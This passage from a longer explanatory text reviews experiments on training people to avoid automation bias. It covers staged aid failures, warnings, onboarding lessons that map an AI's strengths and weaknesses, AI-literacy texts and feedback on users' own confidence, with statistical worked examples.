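The next experiment in the series had 88 students and separated the effect of a failure from the effect of long experience with a working aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first described it in *Misuse of automation*, and it is also the second of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012. The researchers told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnosis before confirming it.

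They divided the students into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The other two groups had the same sequences without the early failure. The table shows how many students followed the final, wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
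|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Reichenbach and colleagues report that this difference is significant (p < 0.03). An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the result needs support from other experiments. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected a long run of successes to make people careless.

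They had expected this because they thought of trust as the result of two feedback loops. In the first loop, correct diagnoses raise trust, so people check less. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less does no harm, so people check even less. In the second loop, a failure lowers trust and people check more. The ratings suggest that the second loop is much stronger. Students who experienced an early failure immediately lost a good deal of trust, and their trust was still lower after five correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. This estimate is rough because the last trust rating before the second failure came after only 15 correct diagnoses.

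Reacting more strongly to failures than to successes can be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks an aid is equally likely to fail once in 100 cases or once in five. A correct diagnosis is 0.99 ÷ 0.8 = 1.24 times as likely from the better aid, so it is weak evidence that the aid is the better one. A wrong diagnosis is 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20 times as likely from the worse aid. The user would need about 14 correct diagnoses to cancel out one wrong one, which is not far from the estimate of 20. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry appears whenever people initially believe that failures are probably rare. In Li and Steyvers' learning model, one wrong answer similarly moved a person's expectation several times as far as a right one.

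Over the session, students who had experienced an early failure looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this difference did not shrink as their trust recovered. They also did not take measurably longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. This is close to what a trainer would want, because the students regained their trust in the aid but kept checking it. A trainer who judged the early failure by a trust questionnaire at the end of the session would have missed most of its benefit.

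### What a warning achieves

Every participant in both experiments received a warning, so the results show what experiencing failures adds to a warning, but not what the warning itself achieved. Perhaps more than nine of the 44 students without an earlier failure would have followed the wrong diagnosis if nobody had told them to cross-check. Testing this would require a group that gets no warning.

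*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments on warnings in a medical setting. People who work with a biased AI system can adopt its bias in their own decisions, and the paper reports that explicit information about AI errors reduced this effect. Warnings can evidently help, at least against this kind of influence.

People may follow instructions without benefiting from them. In the first of the 2012 experiments, which had 56 participants, 18 people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had looked up every reading needed to see that it was wrong. In a comparison group without the aid, 93% identified the same fault correctly. People who caught the aid's error spent more time on each reading when the data contradicted the diagnosis than when the aid was right, but those who followed the wrong diagnosis did not.

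Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people were looking at the readings without taking them in. In the second experiment, they stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked up everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had gaps in their recall.

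So telling trainees to "always cross-check" can get them to click through the readings without thinking about them. A trainer might do better to have trainees say, before they accept a diagnosis, what a reading shows and what they would expect it to show if the diagnosis were right. This is aimed at the thinking that trainees skipped, but none of these experiments tested it.

Professionals are prone to a related problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study from the University of Nottingham, in which people reading mammograms found a median of 71% of cancers in general but only 39% when the AI system had wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They looked less often and for less time at the images that contained cancer.

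### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, seems to rule out much of what trainers hope to achieve. Its abstract states that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It adds that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

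The claim is well supported if "prevent" means "eliminate". Of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure, two still followed a wrong diagnosis, although all 44 had also been warned and had practised finding faults by hand. That is 4.5%, but with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 15%. After training with misses, two of 11 students still overlooked each fault the system missed. Working in a crew doesn't appear to solve the problem either. Bahner and colleagues cite a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues as part of their evidence that automation bias is persistent and hard to avoid.

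But if "prevent" means "reduce", the experiments are evidence against the claim. Among the 88 students, one early failure was associated with a fall in commission errors from about 20% to 4.5%. In the smaller study, experiencing misses reduced omission errors at the first missed fault from 80% to 18%. Manzey himself seems to accept this, since the 2012 paper suggests that experiencing failures directly may be an effective countermeasure.

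Whether training reduces errors or eliminates them affects what else an organisation needs. Training that cuts the proportion of people who follow a wrong diagnosis by three quarters is well worth having, but an employer who treated it as a complete solution and removed a second check that catches 90% of errors would be worse off. The second check alone would let through 2% of wrong diagnoses (20% × 10%), compared with 4.5% for training alone. Using both would let through about 0.5%, provided that the second check works equally well on the errors that remain.

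People sometimes argue that training is useless based on studies that have no untrained group for comparison. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot errors, and then worked through six diagnostic cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the experimenters put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The newsletter concludes that formal training in AI literacy doesn't prevent automation bias. However, all 44 physicians had the training, so the trial compares good advice with bad advice among trained people. It can show that trained physicians are still vulnerable to bad advice, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse, or by how much.

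The type of training matters too. Twenty hours on how language models work teaches something very different from watching the aid itself fail on a case where one has just accepted its advice. Results from one aid also may not carry over in detail to another. Even within the Berlin experiments, where the task was much the same, the proportion of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about an eighth to three quarters.

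The evidence in favour of training is also incomplete, because these studies focused on over-reliance, and Reichenbach and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. The lecture on the dangers of automation in the earlier example would have looked good by the same standard. The students who experienced an early failure took no longer over each diagnosis, which is reassuring, but some of them may still have become too suspicious.

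### When failures are too rare to meet in training

The Berlin trainers could make their aid fail as often as they liked. In one study it missed two of the ten practice faults, a failure rate of 20%. Many real aids fail far less often, and a trainer who lets trainees work with such an aid as it is will seldom have a failure to show them. If an aid fails independently in a proportion p of uses, the chance of meeting at least one failure in n uses is

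1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an aid fails once in 1,000 uses, a trainee who sees 50 uses has a 4.9% chance of seeing a failure. To have a 95% chance, they would need to see about 3,000 uses. Trainees are much more likely to see the review program fail, because it is wrong 5% of the time even on long reviews. A moderator who judges 50 long reviews has a 92% chance of seeing an error.

Realistic practice with the rarer kind of failure would also give trainees different impressions through luck. In 50 uses, about 95% of them would never see the aid fail, and might conclude that it never does. Most of the other 5% would see one failure, and might conclude that the aid fails 20 times as often as it does. The trainer can give everyone the same experience only by staging the failure, but then everyone sees the exaggerated rate. A trainee who took the session as a fair sample would need another 450 uses without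 a failure to lower their estimate from one in 50 to one in 500, which is still twice the true rate.

Whether this exaggeration does any harm depends on what the trainee does with it. One possible harm is too much checking. A check is worthwhile if

failure rate × chance that the check catches the failure × loss from an uncaught failure > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of failures. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the check is worthwhile only when an uncaught failure would waste more than about 21 hours of work. Training that exaggerates the rate to one in 50 will lead people to check whenever a failure would waste more than about one hour. They will therefore lose time on unnecessary checks when the potential loss is between about one and 21 hours. If an uncaught failure could kill someone, they should check at either rate, so the exaggeration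 doesn't waste their time.

The other possible harm is that people overrule the aid when it is right. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, the trainee's judgement is right 95% of the time, and the trainee's errors are independent of the aid's. When the trainee and the aid disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The table shows how likely the aid is to be the one that is right, given the failure rate the trainee believes it has.

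| Believed failure rate of the aid | Chance that the aid is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the true rate) | 98% |
| 1 in 50 | 72% |
| 1 in 5 | 17% |

A trainee who thinks the aid fails once in 50 cases will have too little confidence in it but will still side with it. One who thinks it fails once in five, the rate in the Berlin practice session, will overrule it and nearly always be wrong. In this simple case, a trainer can exaggerate the failure rate a good deal without changing whom the trainee sides with, as long as the trainee still thinks the aid's failure rate is below their own error rate, here 5%.

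Unfortunately, showing trainees failures of every function makes it hard to keep failures rare in training. If an aid has four functions and the trainer wants two failures of each, the eight failures would make up 8% of 100 practice cases. Keeping the rate at 2% would take 400 cases.

Trainers can tell trainees the true failure rate, and explain that they have added extra failures so that trainees can practise catching them. Trainees then learn from the warning how often the aid fails, and from the staged failures what a failure looks like and what it is like to miss one. In Gibo and colleagues' experiment with the guiding force, people who knew how reliable the force currently was adjusted to it sooner than those who had to find out for themselves, so a stated rate can influence behaviour. But people may give a stated rate less weight than a failure they have just failed to catch. Zonca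 and colleagues' participants kept misusing advisers even after they knew how good the advisers were.

Training could also start with a failure and follow it with a long run of successes. The closest evidence comes from the 88-student experiment. After one failure and 20 correct diagnoses, trust had recovered much of the way, while checking stayed almost complete. These students had seen a failure rate of about 5% (1 in 21), much lower than the 20% in the earlier training. Two of these 22 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had seen only five correct diagnoses after the failure. This difference is too small to show that the longer run of successes weakened the lesson.

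Early failures can also backfire. In Lebiere and colleagues' simulations, early failures led the model to avoid the automated pointer, so it then encountered few successes that might have raised its estimate of the pointer again. The Berlin students, by contrast, saw the aid's diagnosis for every fault, whatever they thought of the aid. A trainer who begins with a failure should therefore make sure that trainees keep using the aid, or at least keep seeing its results, until they have also seen how often it is right.

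## Explaining before use what the system does well and badly

Staged failures show trainees what an error looks like, but a trainer who knows where an aid tends to fail can also tell trainees where before they start work. Researchers call a short course of this kind onboarding. For the review program, the trainer could simply tell trainees, in one sentence, that it is right on 95% of long reviews and 60% of short ones.

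Users are often given only limited information about a system, such as a single score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard set of exam-style questions for language models, may mean little to an everyday user. It suggests giving people reports of how a model is likely to behave, which could correct their wrong guesses about where it does well. To write such a report, whoever trains the users has to find out where the model fails and which failures users don't already expect.

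### Finding the cases where people rely wrongly

In a 2022 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, participants had to describe for themselves the areas where an AI system was strong or weak. Only half described these areas correctly, and that half did significantly better at the task than the rest. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues therefore developed a method that finds and describes such areas automatically (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023).

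The method needs a set of past cases with four facts about each: the right answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gave without the AI, and whether a person who had the AI followed it. The last fact matters because a lesson is useful only if it changes what people do. Mozannar and colleagues measure the value of teaching a rule for a group of cases as

gain = errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make by following the rule

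Suppose moderators like A judge 100 short reviews. They label 70% correctly on their own, and the program labels 60% correctly. If they follow the program on 80 reviews, without being able to tell which of its labels are right, they get 62 reviews right. With the rule "decide for yourself", they would get 70 right, a gain of eight. If they follow the program on only ten reviews, they get 69 right, and the same rule would add just one.

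To find groups with a large gain, the method converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. It then searches for a region, meaning the cases within some distance of a central point, and labels it "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". It adjusts the region's centre, size and shape to maximise the gain. In one test, each region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases, and the same choice had to be right for at least 80% of them. The method adds regions one at a time and counts each new gain on top of the earlier ones. Outside all the regions, people keep their existing habits.

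Mozannar and colleagues first tested the method in computer simulations. Someone who followed ten learned rules exactly would have made errors on 17.8% of new traffic images, compared with about 19% for rules from three other methods. They also tested whether the method could recover the known strengths and weaknesses of a simulated AI and simulated people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 on traffic images and 0.17 on exam questions. A rule can therefore improve decisions without accurately describing what an AI does well, so trainers should be careful about presenting it as a fact about the AI.

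### Turning a region into a lesson

Trainees need a region described in words before they can use it. The method prompts a language model to write a summary that distinguishes 15 cases inside the region from five outside it, using a short description of each. The method then finds the outside case that fits the summary best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and prompts the model again.

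Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of images showing highways at night without cars. The first summary didn't mention that there were no cars, because image captions mention cars only when there are some. After the method added a busy city street as a counterexample, the final summary described a clear, uncongested highway at night. Outside examples also mattered for a set of images that all contained an apple. The model wrote "fruit" when given only images from the set and "apple" when also given images from outside it.

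Before the lessons, trainees practise a few cases alone. They also read a card that gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on several types of case. Each lesson covers one region. Trainees judge an example while they can see the AI's answer, then find out whether they and the AI were right. Next, they read the region's description, the rule for it, and how accurate people and the AI are there. They can also browse other examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

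### What the lessons added

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks with people recruited online. In one, participants decided whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. An AI system gave them its answer, its confidence and a box around any light it had found. In the other, participants answered MMLU questions, and GPT-3.5 gave them an answer and a one-sentence explanation for each. The traffic task had 50 people in each condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

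| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI, rules on screen but no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI, lessons and rules on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On the traffic task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after a correction for multiple comparisons). People also pressed the button for the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. But because people and the AI were about equally accurate, using the AI more often at random would have left their accuracy near 79%. They must have become better either at choosing when to use it or at spotting traffic lights themselves.

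Another group helps to separate these explanations. They practised with feedback on examples from regions found by a different method, but saw no descriptions or rules. They reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. However, the 2.2-point difference between them and the group with full lessons could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.9. The lessons probably helped, but it is less certain that the descriptions were the reason.

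Showing people the rules without teaching them brought no significant gain on the traffic task, but accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than after the lessons, so the experiment doesn't show that teaching works better than display. People who were both taught and shown the rules did worse than people who had either one alone, which is hard to explain except by chance or distraction. On the exam questions, showing the rules alone lowered accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after the correction (p = 0.10).

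Lessons did not improve performance on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was 20 points more accurate than people, and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already showed people when to doubt it. Moderator B also has little use for a map of the review program, for the first of these reasons.

Everyone in the experiments read the introductory card, including those who got no lessons. The results therefore show what lessons add to a card, and the effect would probably have been larger if the comparison group had received no information at all. The traffic card listed people's average accuracy as 72%, but the participants were right 78.5% of the time on their own, so the card made the AI look better relative to them than it was.

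The card also listed the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. Users can't tell which figure applies to an image, because they would first have to know whether it contains any lights. But they can tell from the figures that the AI misses lights more often than it reports lights that aren't there. If half of the images contained one to four lights and the other half none, the AI would be right 82% of the time when it reported a light and 69% of the time when it didn't. A user who knew this would look more carefully at the images where the AI found nothing.

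### Knowing which way an aid errs

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling people about this kind of imbalance helps. Seventy people, mostly young women from a Canadian university community, searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. Half the images contained one. In two of the four test blocks, an automated aid drew a box wherever it detected a mine. The aid was right on 83% of images in both blocks, but its errors differed between the two.

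| Per 100 images | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms, out of 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Chance of a mine if the aid drew a box | 87% | 79% |
| Chance of no mine if it drew none | 80% | 88% |

With few false alarms, a person should be more suspicious of images without a box, and with many, of images with one. Before each block with the aid, Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants whether its false-alarm rate was high or low, and that the setting also affected how many mines it would find. They measured performance with two numbers:

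sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is the d′ that Wiczorek and Meyer used, and bias measures how reluctant someone is to report a mine. The aid's own sensitivity was about 2 in both blocks, but its bias was 0.20 in the block with few false alarms and −0.29 in the block with many.

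People who didn't know about the setting partly followed this change. Their bias was 1.12 with few false alarms and 1.01 with many, so they reported mines more readily when the aid did. The bias of those who knew hardly changed (1.12 and 1.09). Mines were equally common in both blocks, so people had no good reason to change their standard, and knowing about the setting seems to have protected them from the aid's influence.

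The explanation did not make participants better at finding mines. Sensitivity was no higher in the informed group. Participants were right on 81% or 82% of images with the aid, compared with 84% in their second block without it. But the informed group trusted the aid more (p = 0.04).

The instruction may have been too general to help. It indicated roughly how many of the boxes were wrong, but not which ones. It also overstated the problem by giving the false-alarm rates as 12% and 24% of all trials. Those were percentages of the trials without a mine, and the rates across all trials were 6% and 12%. Participants also got no feedback during the test blocks that could have helped them learn what false alarms looked like.

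### Disclosing an AI's weaknesses

Some disclosures describe how a system can fail instead of how often. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied one of these with 418 lay people in Britain and an AI system that classified skin lesions. All but one group saw two example predictions in the introduction, which were both confident, both doubtful or one of each. One group that saw a confident and a doubtful prediction also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

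Participants then assessed 15 predictions. Each came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for good estimates. They did not make a diagnosis. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance.

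Only the disclosure of limitations reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual predictions, not for trust in the system as a whole. The set of cases a person happened to see, out of five, explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. People also hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so the three ratings may measure mostly the same thing.

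Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve with experience, but it did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, and nobody can tell how accurate an AI is from its answers alone, so this result is less discouraging than it sounds. We can also learn little about reliance from the study, because participants had no decision of their own to make.

A more direct test is whether explaining an AI's weaknesses improves performance. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, report that it improved the joint performance of person and AI when the situation kept changing while the operator worked. This suggests that teaching people about an AI's weaknesses can help outside tasks where they judge one image at a time.

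However, information about weaknesses may not add much if the aid already displays a useful confidence score. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested an AI system that explained where and why it might be wrong, based on its past mistakes. When predicting people's incomes, participants without AI were right 78% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who saw the AI's decision with this self-assessment and 82.5% for those who saw it with an explanation based on confidence.

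### General lessons about AI

A description of what a system does well and badly has to be made separately for each system, so one alternative is to teach people about AI in general. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text of this kind with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. It explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its risks and limitations with examples, and gave advice on using it well. A control group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

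| | Control text | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Accepted right solutions | 80.9% | 63.2% |

The fall in acceptance was significant for right solutions (p = 0.025) but not for wrong ones. With so few pupils, the 95% confidence interval for wrong solutions is wide. It runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the text could have prevented many errors or none.

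Overall, the pupils who had read the text accepted fewer solutions than the control group, 56% compared with 68%, and were no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Counting accepted right solutions as hits and accepted wrong ones as false alarms, Knocton and colleagues' formula gives a sensitivity of about 0.7 for the control group and 0.4 for the pupils who read the text. These are rough figures from group averages, but they don't suggest that the text taught pupils to recognise wrong solutions.

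Pupils' own reports may help explain this. Those who read the full text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

Two features of the study could have exaggerated the harm. A pupil who declined ChatGPT's solution had to choose from four other answers, because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's. A pupil who only wanted to check a correct solution therefore counted as rejecting it, and a text that encourages checking would produce more such cases. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils for reading the intervention text in under 30 seconds. If less careful readers stayed in the control group, the two groups were not quite comparable.

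Other general lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru describe a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify the AI's answers did the same. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Because that text named a type of case that calls for care, it was closer to a simple description of what the system does well and badly than to a general warning. Chiang and Yin studied the subject again in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

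Longer teaching may also work better than a four-minute text. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), pupils who had attended a workshop on AI were better than other pupils at judging whether a language model's answers to science questions were correct. But the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. The test also took place only two days after the workshop.

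People may judge an AI's advice better if they know the subject than if they know about AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students who knew more about programming were better at accepting right suggestions and rejecting misleading ones in a programming task. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people at all five levels of mathematical and machine-learning expertise trusted recommendations they should not have trusted. The paper recommends giving users relevant, selected information about a system rather than simply more of it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people who considered themselves more AI-literate were also more overconfident about their results with ChatGPT. These studies compared people who already differed, so they can't show what effect a course would have.

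### Warning about every case or about particular ones

The simplest general lesson to teach users is to be sceptical. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave people advice on classifying images and made the advice worse during part of the experiment. They told some participants to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice, and gave others a neutral instruction. A summary from the researchers' university, TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, reports that calling for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to make it worse.

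We can model a person as rejecting a recommendation when their doubt about it passes a threshold. A general warning lowers the threshold, so the person rejects more recommendations, both right and wrong, but gains no new way to tell them apart. A map of the types of case where the aid often fails raises their doubt only about those cases, so it can make them reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

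Suppose a moderator using the review program takes its label on 80% of reviews, whatever their length, and decides alone on the rest. A general warning reduces this to 60% on both long and short reviews. A map also reduces the overall rate to 60%, but the moderator now takes every label on long reviews and only a fifth of those on short ones.

| | Right labels taken | Wrong labels taken | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
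|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| After a general warning | 60% | 60% | 74.5% | 66.5% |
| After learning the map | 69% | 29% | 81.5% | 73.5% |

The warning reduces over-reliance by 20 percentage points but makes both moderators less accurate, because the program is more accurate on average than either of them. The map prevents many more errors than the warning does, without reducing their use of the program any more.

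Experiments support one half of this argument better than the other. The results of Peters and Scharlau and of Puppart and Aru fit the claim that warnings mainly shift acceptance, though Puppart and Aru's sample was very small. The texts and reminders that reduced both kinds of error don't fit it, possibly because a warning can lead people to check, which improves discrimination if they have the means to do it. A pupil can verify the steps in a maths solution, and the Berlin students could look up raw data when told to cross-check the aid. There is much less to check in a blurred photograph or a short hotel review.

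The best evidence for teaching people a map of where an aid does well and badly is the gain on the traffic task, where greater use of the AI could not have raised accuracy by itself. But this is only one result, and the same method gave no gain on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues also didn't report separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would teach one group a map, give a second group a general warning and a third neither, and then compare both acceptance rates across the groups.

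Even a good description of what a system does well and badly can be wrong for some of the people who learn it. Mozannar and colleagues built theirs from the decisions of 25 people, so its rules suit a typical user but not someone like B, who does best by accepting every label. The researchers suggest estimating a person's abilities and habits from a few examples of their work, then tailoring the lessons to match.

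## Feedback on users' own trust and self-confidence

Users have to compare an aid's ability with their own, so they need an accurate view of their own skill as well as lessons about where the aid fails. Several researchers have therefore tried giving people feedback about themselves, such as how well they perform, how closely their confidence matches their results, or whether they trust the aid too much.

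### People who overestimate their own results

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave logic questions with four possible answers to 249 people recruited online. People answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. After those six, people estimated how many of their final answers were right, and 101 of them overestimated.

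| First six questions | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR (good advice taken) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR (bad advice resisted) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

People who overestimated themselves relied too little on the AI, though they would have got 67% right by always following it. He et al. link this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it.

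Causation could also run the other way, because the final scores reflected how people had used the advice. Someone who turned down three good corrections got a lower score and so was more likely to count as an overestimator. The RSR figures are also rough, since the AI gave each person only two wrong answers in this part of the experiment.

### Why one tutorial can help one user and harm another

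About half of the participants then worked through a tutorial of four more questions. After each one they saw the right answer, and those who had got it wrong read why it was right and theirs was wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six final questions with the AI. The table shows the results for people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score.

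| | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| RAIR | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Both groups estimated their scores more accurately after the tutorial, but the underestimators' reliance on the AI became significantly worse. The overestimators' reliance improved, but not enough to pass the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

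The same tutorial could do both. Suppose two users follow whichever they believe is more accurate, themselves or the AI. The AI is right 67% of the time, and both users initially know this. But it gets two of the four tutorial questions wrong, so both lower their estimate of its accuracy to 58%.

| | True accuracy alone | Believed accuracy before | Believed accuracy after | Decision before | Decision after |
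|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident user | 45% | 75% | 45% | Overrule the AI | Follow the AI |
| Underconfident user | 60% | 50% | 60% | Follow the AI | Overrule the AI |

The tutorial has given both users a perfectly accurate view of themselves. The overconfident user starts following the AI and gains 22 percentage points, while the underconfident user starts overruling it and loses seven. The second user loses accuracy by underestimating the AI. Underestimating themselves had done no harm, because the AI was better. These numbers are invented, but He and colleagues offer a similar explanation: people who learn that they are better than they thought may conclude that they are also better than the AI, or may lose confidence in the AI after seeing it fail. They recommend showing people the strengths and weaknesses of both themselves and the AI. In the example, a tutorial in which the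 AI was right as often as in real use would have prevented the loss.

But luck could explain much of the result. Suppose everybody has a 60% chance of getting any question right and always guesses that they got four out of six. People who happen to score three or fewer count as overestimators, and people who score five or six count as underestimators. On the next six questions, without any tutorial, the overestimators' average rises from 42% to 60% and the underestimators' falls from 87% to 60%. People also seem to get better at judging themselves, because the average error among those who misjudged their first score falls from 1.39 questions to 0.96, a drop of 31%. In the experiment it fell from 1.67 to 1.14, a drop of 32%.

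Separating the tutorial's effect from luck would require knowing how under- and overestimators changed without it, but He and colleagues' before-and-after analysis covers only people who took it. On the last six questions, they found no significant difference in accuracy or any measure of reliance between everyone who had taken the tutorial and everyone who had not. They suggest that the benefits and harms cancelled out, but a tutorial that had no effect would give the same result. According to He and colleagues, a machine-learning literacy lesson by Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task and left the others' reliance unchanged. This is further evidence that training affects users unequally, but it shows a difference in benefit rather than harm.

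### Telling people that their trust is inappropriate

A system can tell people when their trust is wrong, instead of teaching them about their skill. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an experiment from the University of Western Australia, tried this with people who managed uncrewed vehicle missions by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Whenever their trust was inappropriate, people in one group got feedback telling them to take their time and check the information on the display carefully. A second group got no such feedback. Everyone worked with both a less and a more transparent version of the automation, where transparency means how much the display reveals about the automation and its advice.

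The feedback did not make people more accurate in accepting and rejecting advice, but higher transparency did. Higher transparency also improved decision times, workload, trust and usability ratings. The feedback did not add to the benefit of transparency, although a reminder to check the display might be expected to help more when the display shows more information.

The wording of the feedback may be part of the reason. Operators can follow an instruction to take more care without learning how good the automation is or how good they are themselves. Those who trust the automation too much and those who trust it too little need to change in opposite directions, and neither group can work out from "check carefully" which way to change. The general warnings similarly made people more sceptical of advice without helping them to judge it.

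### Matching confidence to accuracy

People also need to know how far to trust each of their own answers. Someone who is right 70% of the time could rely on an aid well if they knew which of their answers were likely to be wrong. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, argue that showing an AI's confidence often fails to help because people weigh it against their own confidence, which may be misleading. They call an answer overconfident if the person was confident and wrong, and underconfident if unsure and right.

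To measure how well confidence matches accuracy over many answers, they group together answers that a person gave with similar confidence, and calculate

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × difference between the group's accuracy and its average confidence)

where each difference counts as positive. For example, suppose a moderator gives half of their answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. With few answers, chance adds to the error. Someone who gives 20 answers with 70% confidence, and really has a 70% chance of being right on each, will still have an average calibration error of about 0.08.

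Ma and colleagues compared three ways of correcting people's confidence as they predicted, without any AI, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. People considered the opposite of their answer, thought of their answer as a bet, or received feedback on how their confidence compared with their results. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy than in a control group, but thinking in bets did not show this benefit. People found considering the opposite more complicated and mentally demanding, and liked it less.

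In a further experiment, people made such predictions with an AI's help. Correcting their confidence improved their performance and reduced under-reliance, but not over-reliance. We would expect this if most people start out overconfident, because when they learn to doubt their own answers, they accept more advice, including wrong advice. Suppose that someone is right on 62% of cases and an AI on 75%, with independent errors. In 100 cases, the AI will be right and the person wrong about 29 times, and the reverse will happen about 16 times. If the person always follows the AI, they will get 13 more answers right overall, but they will also make 16 errors that they would have avoided on their own.

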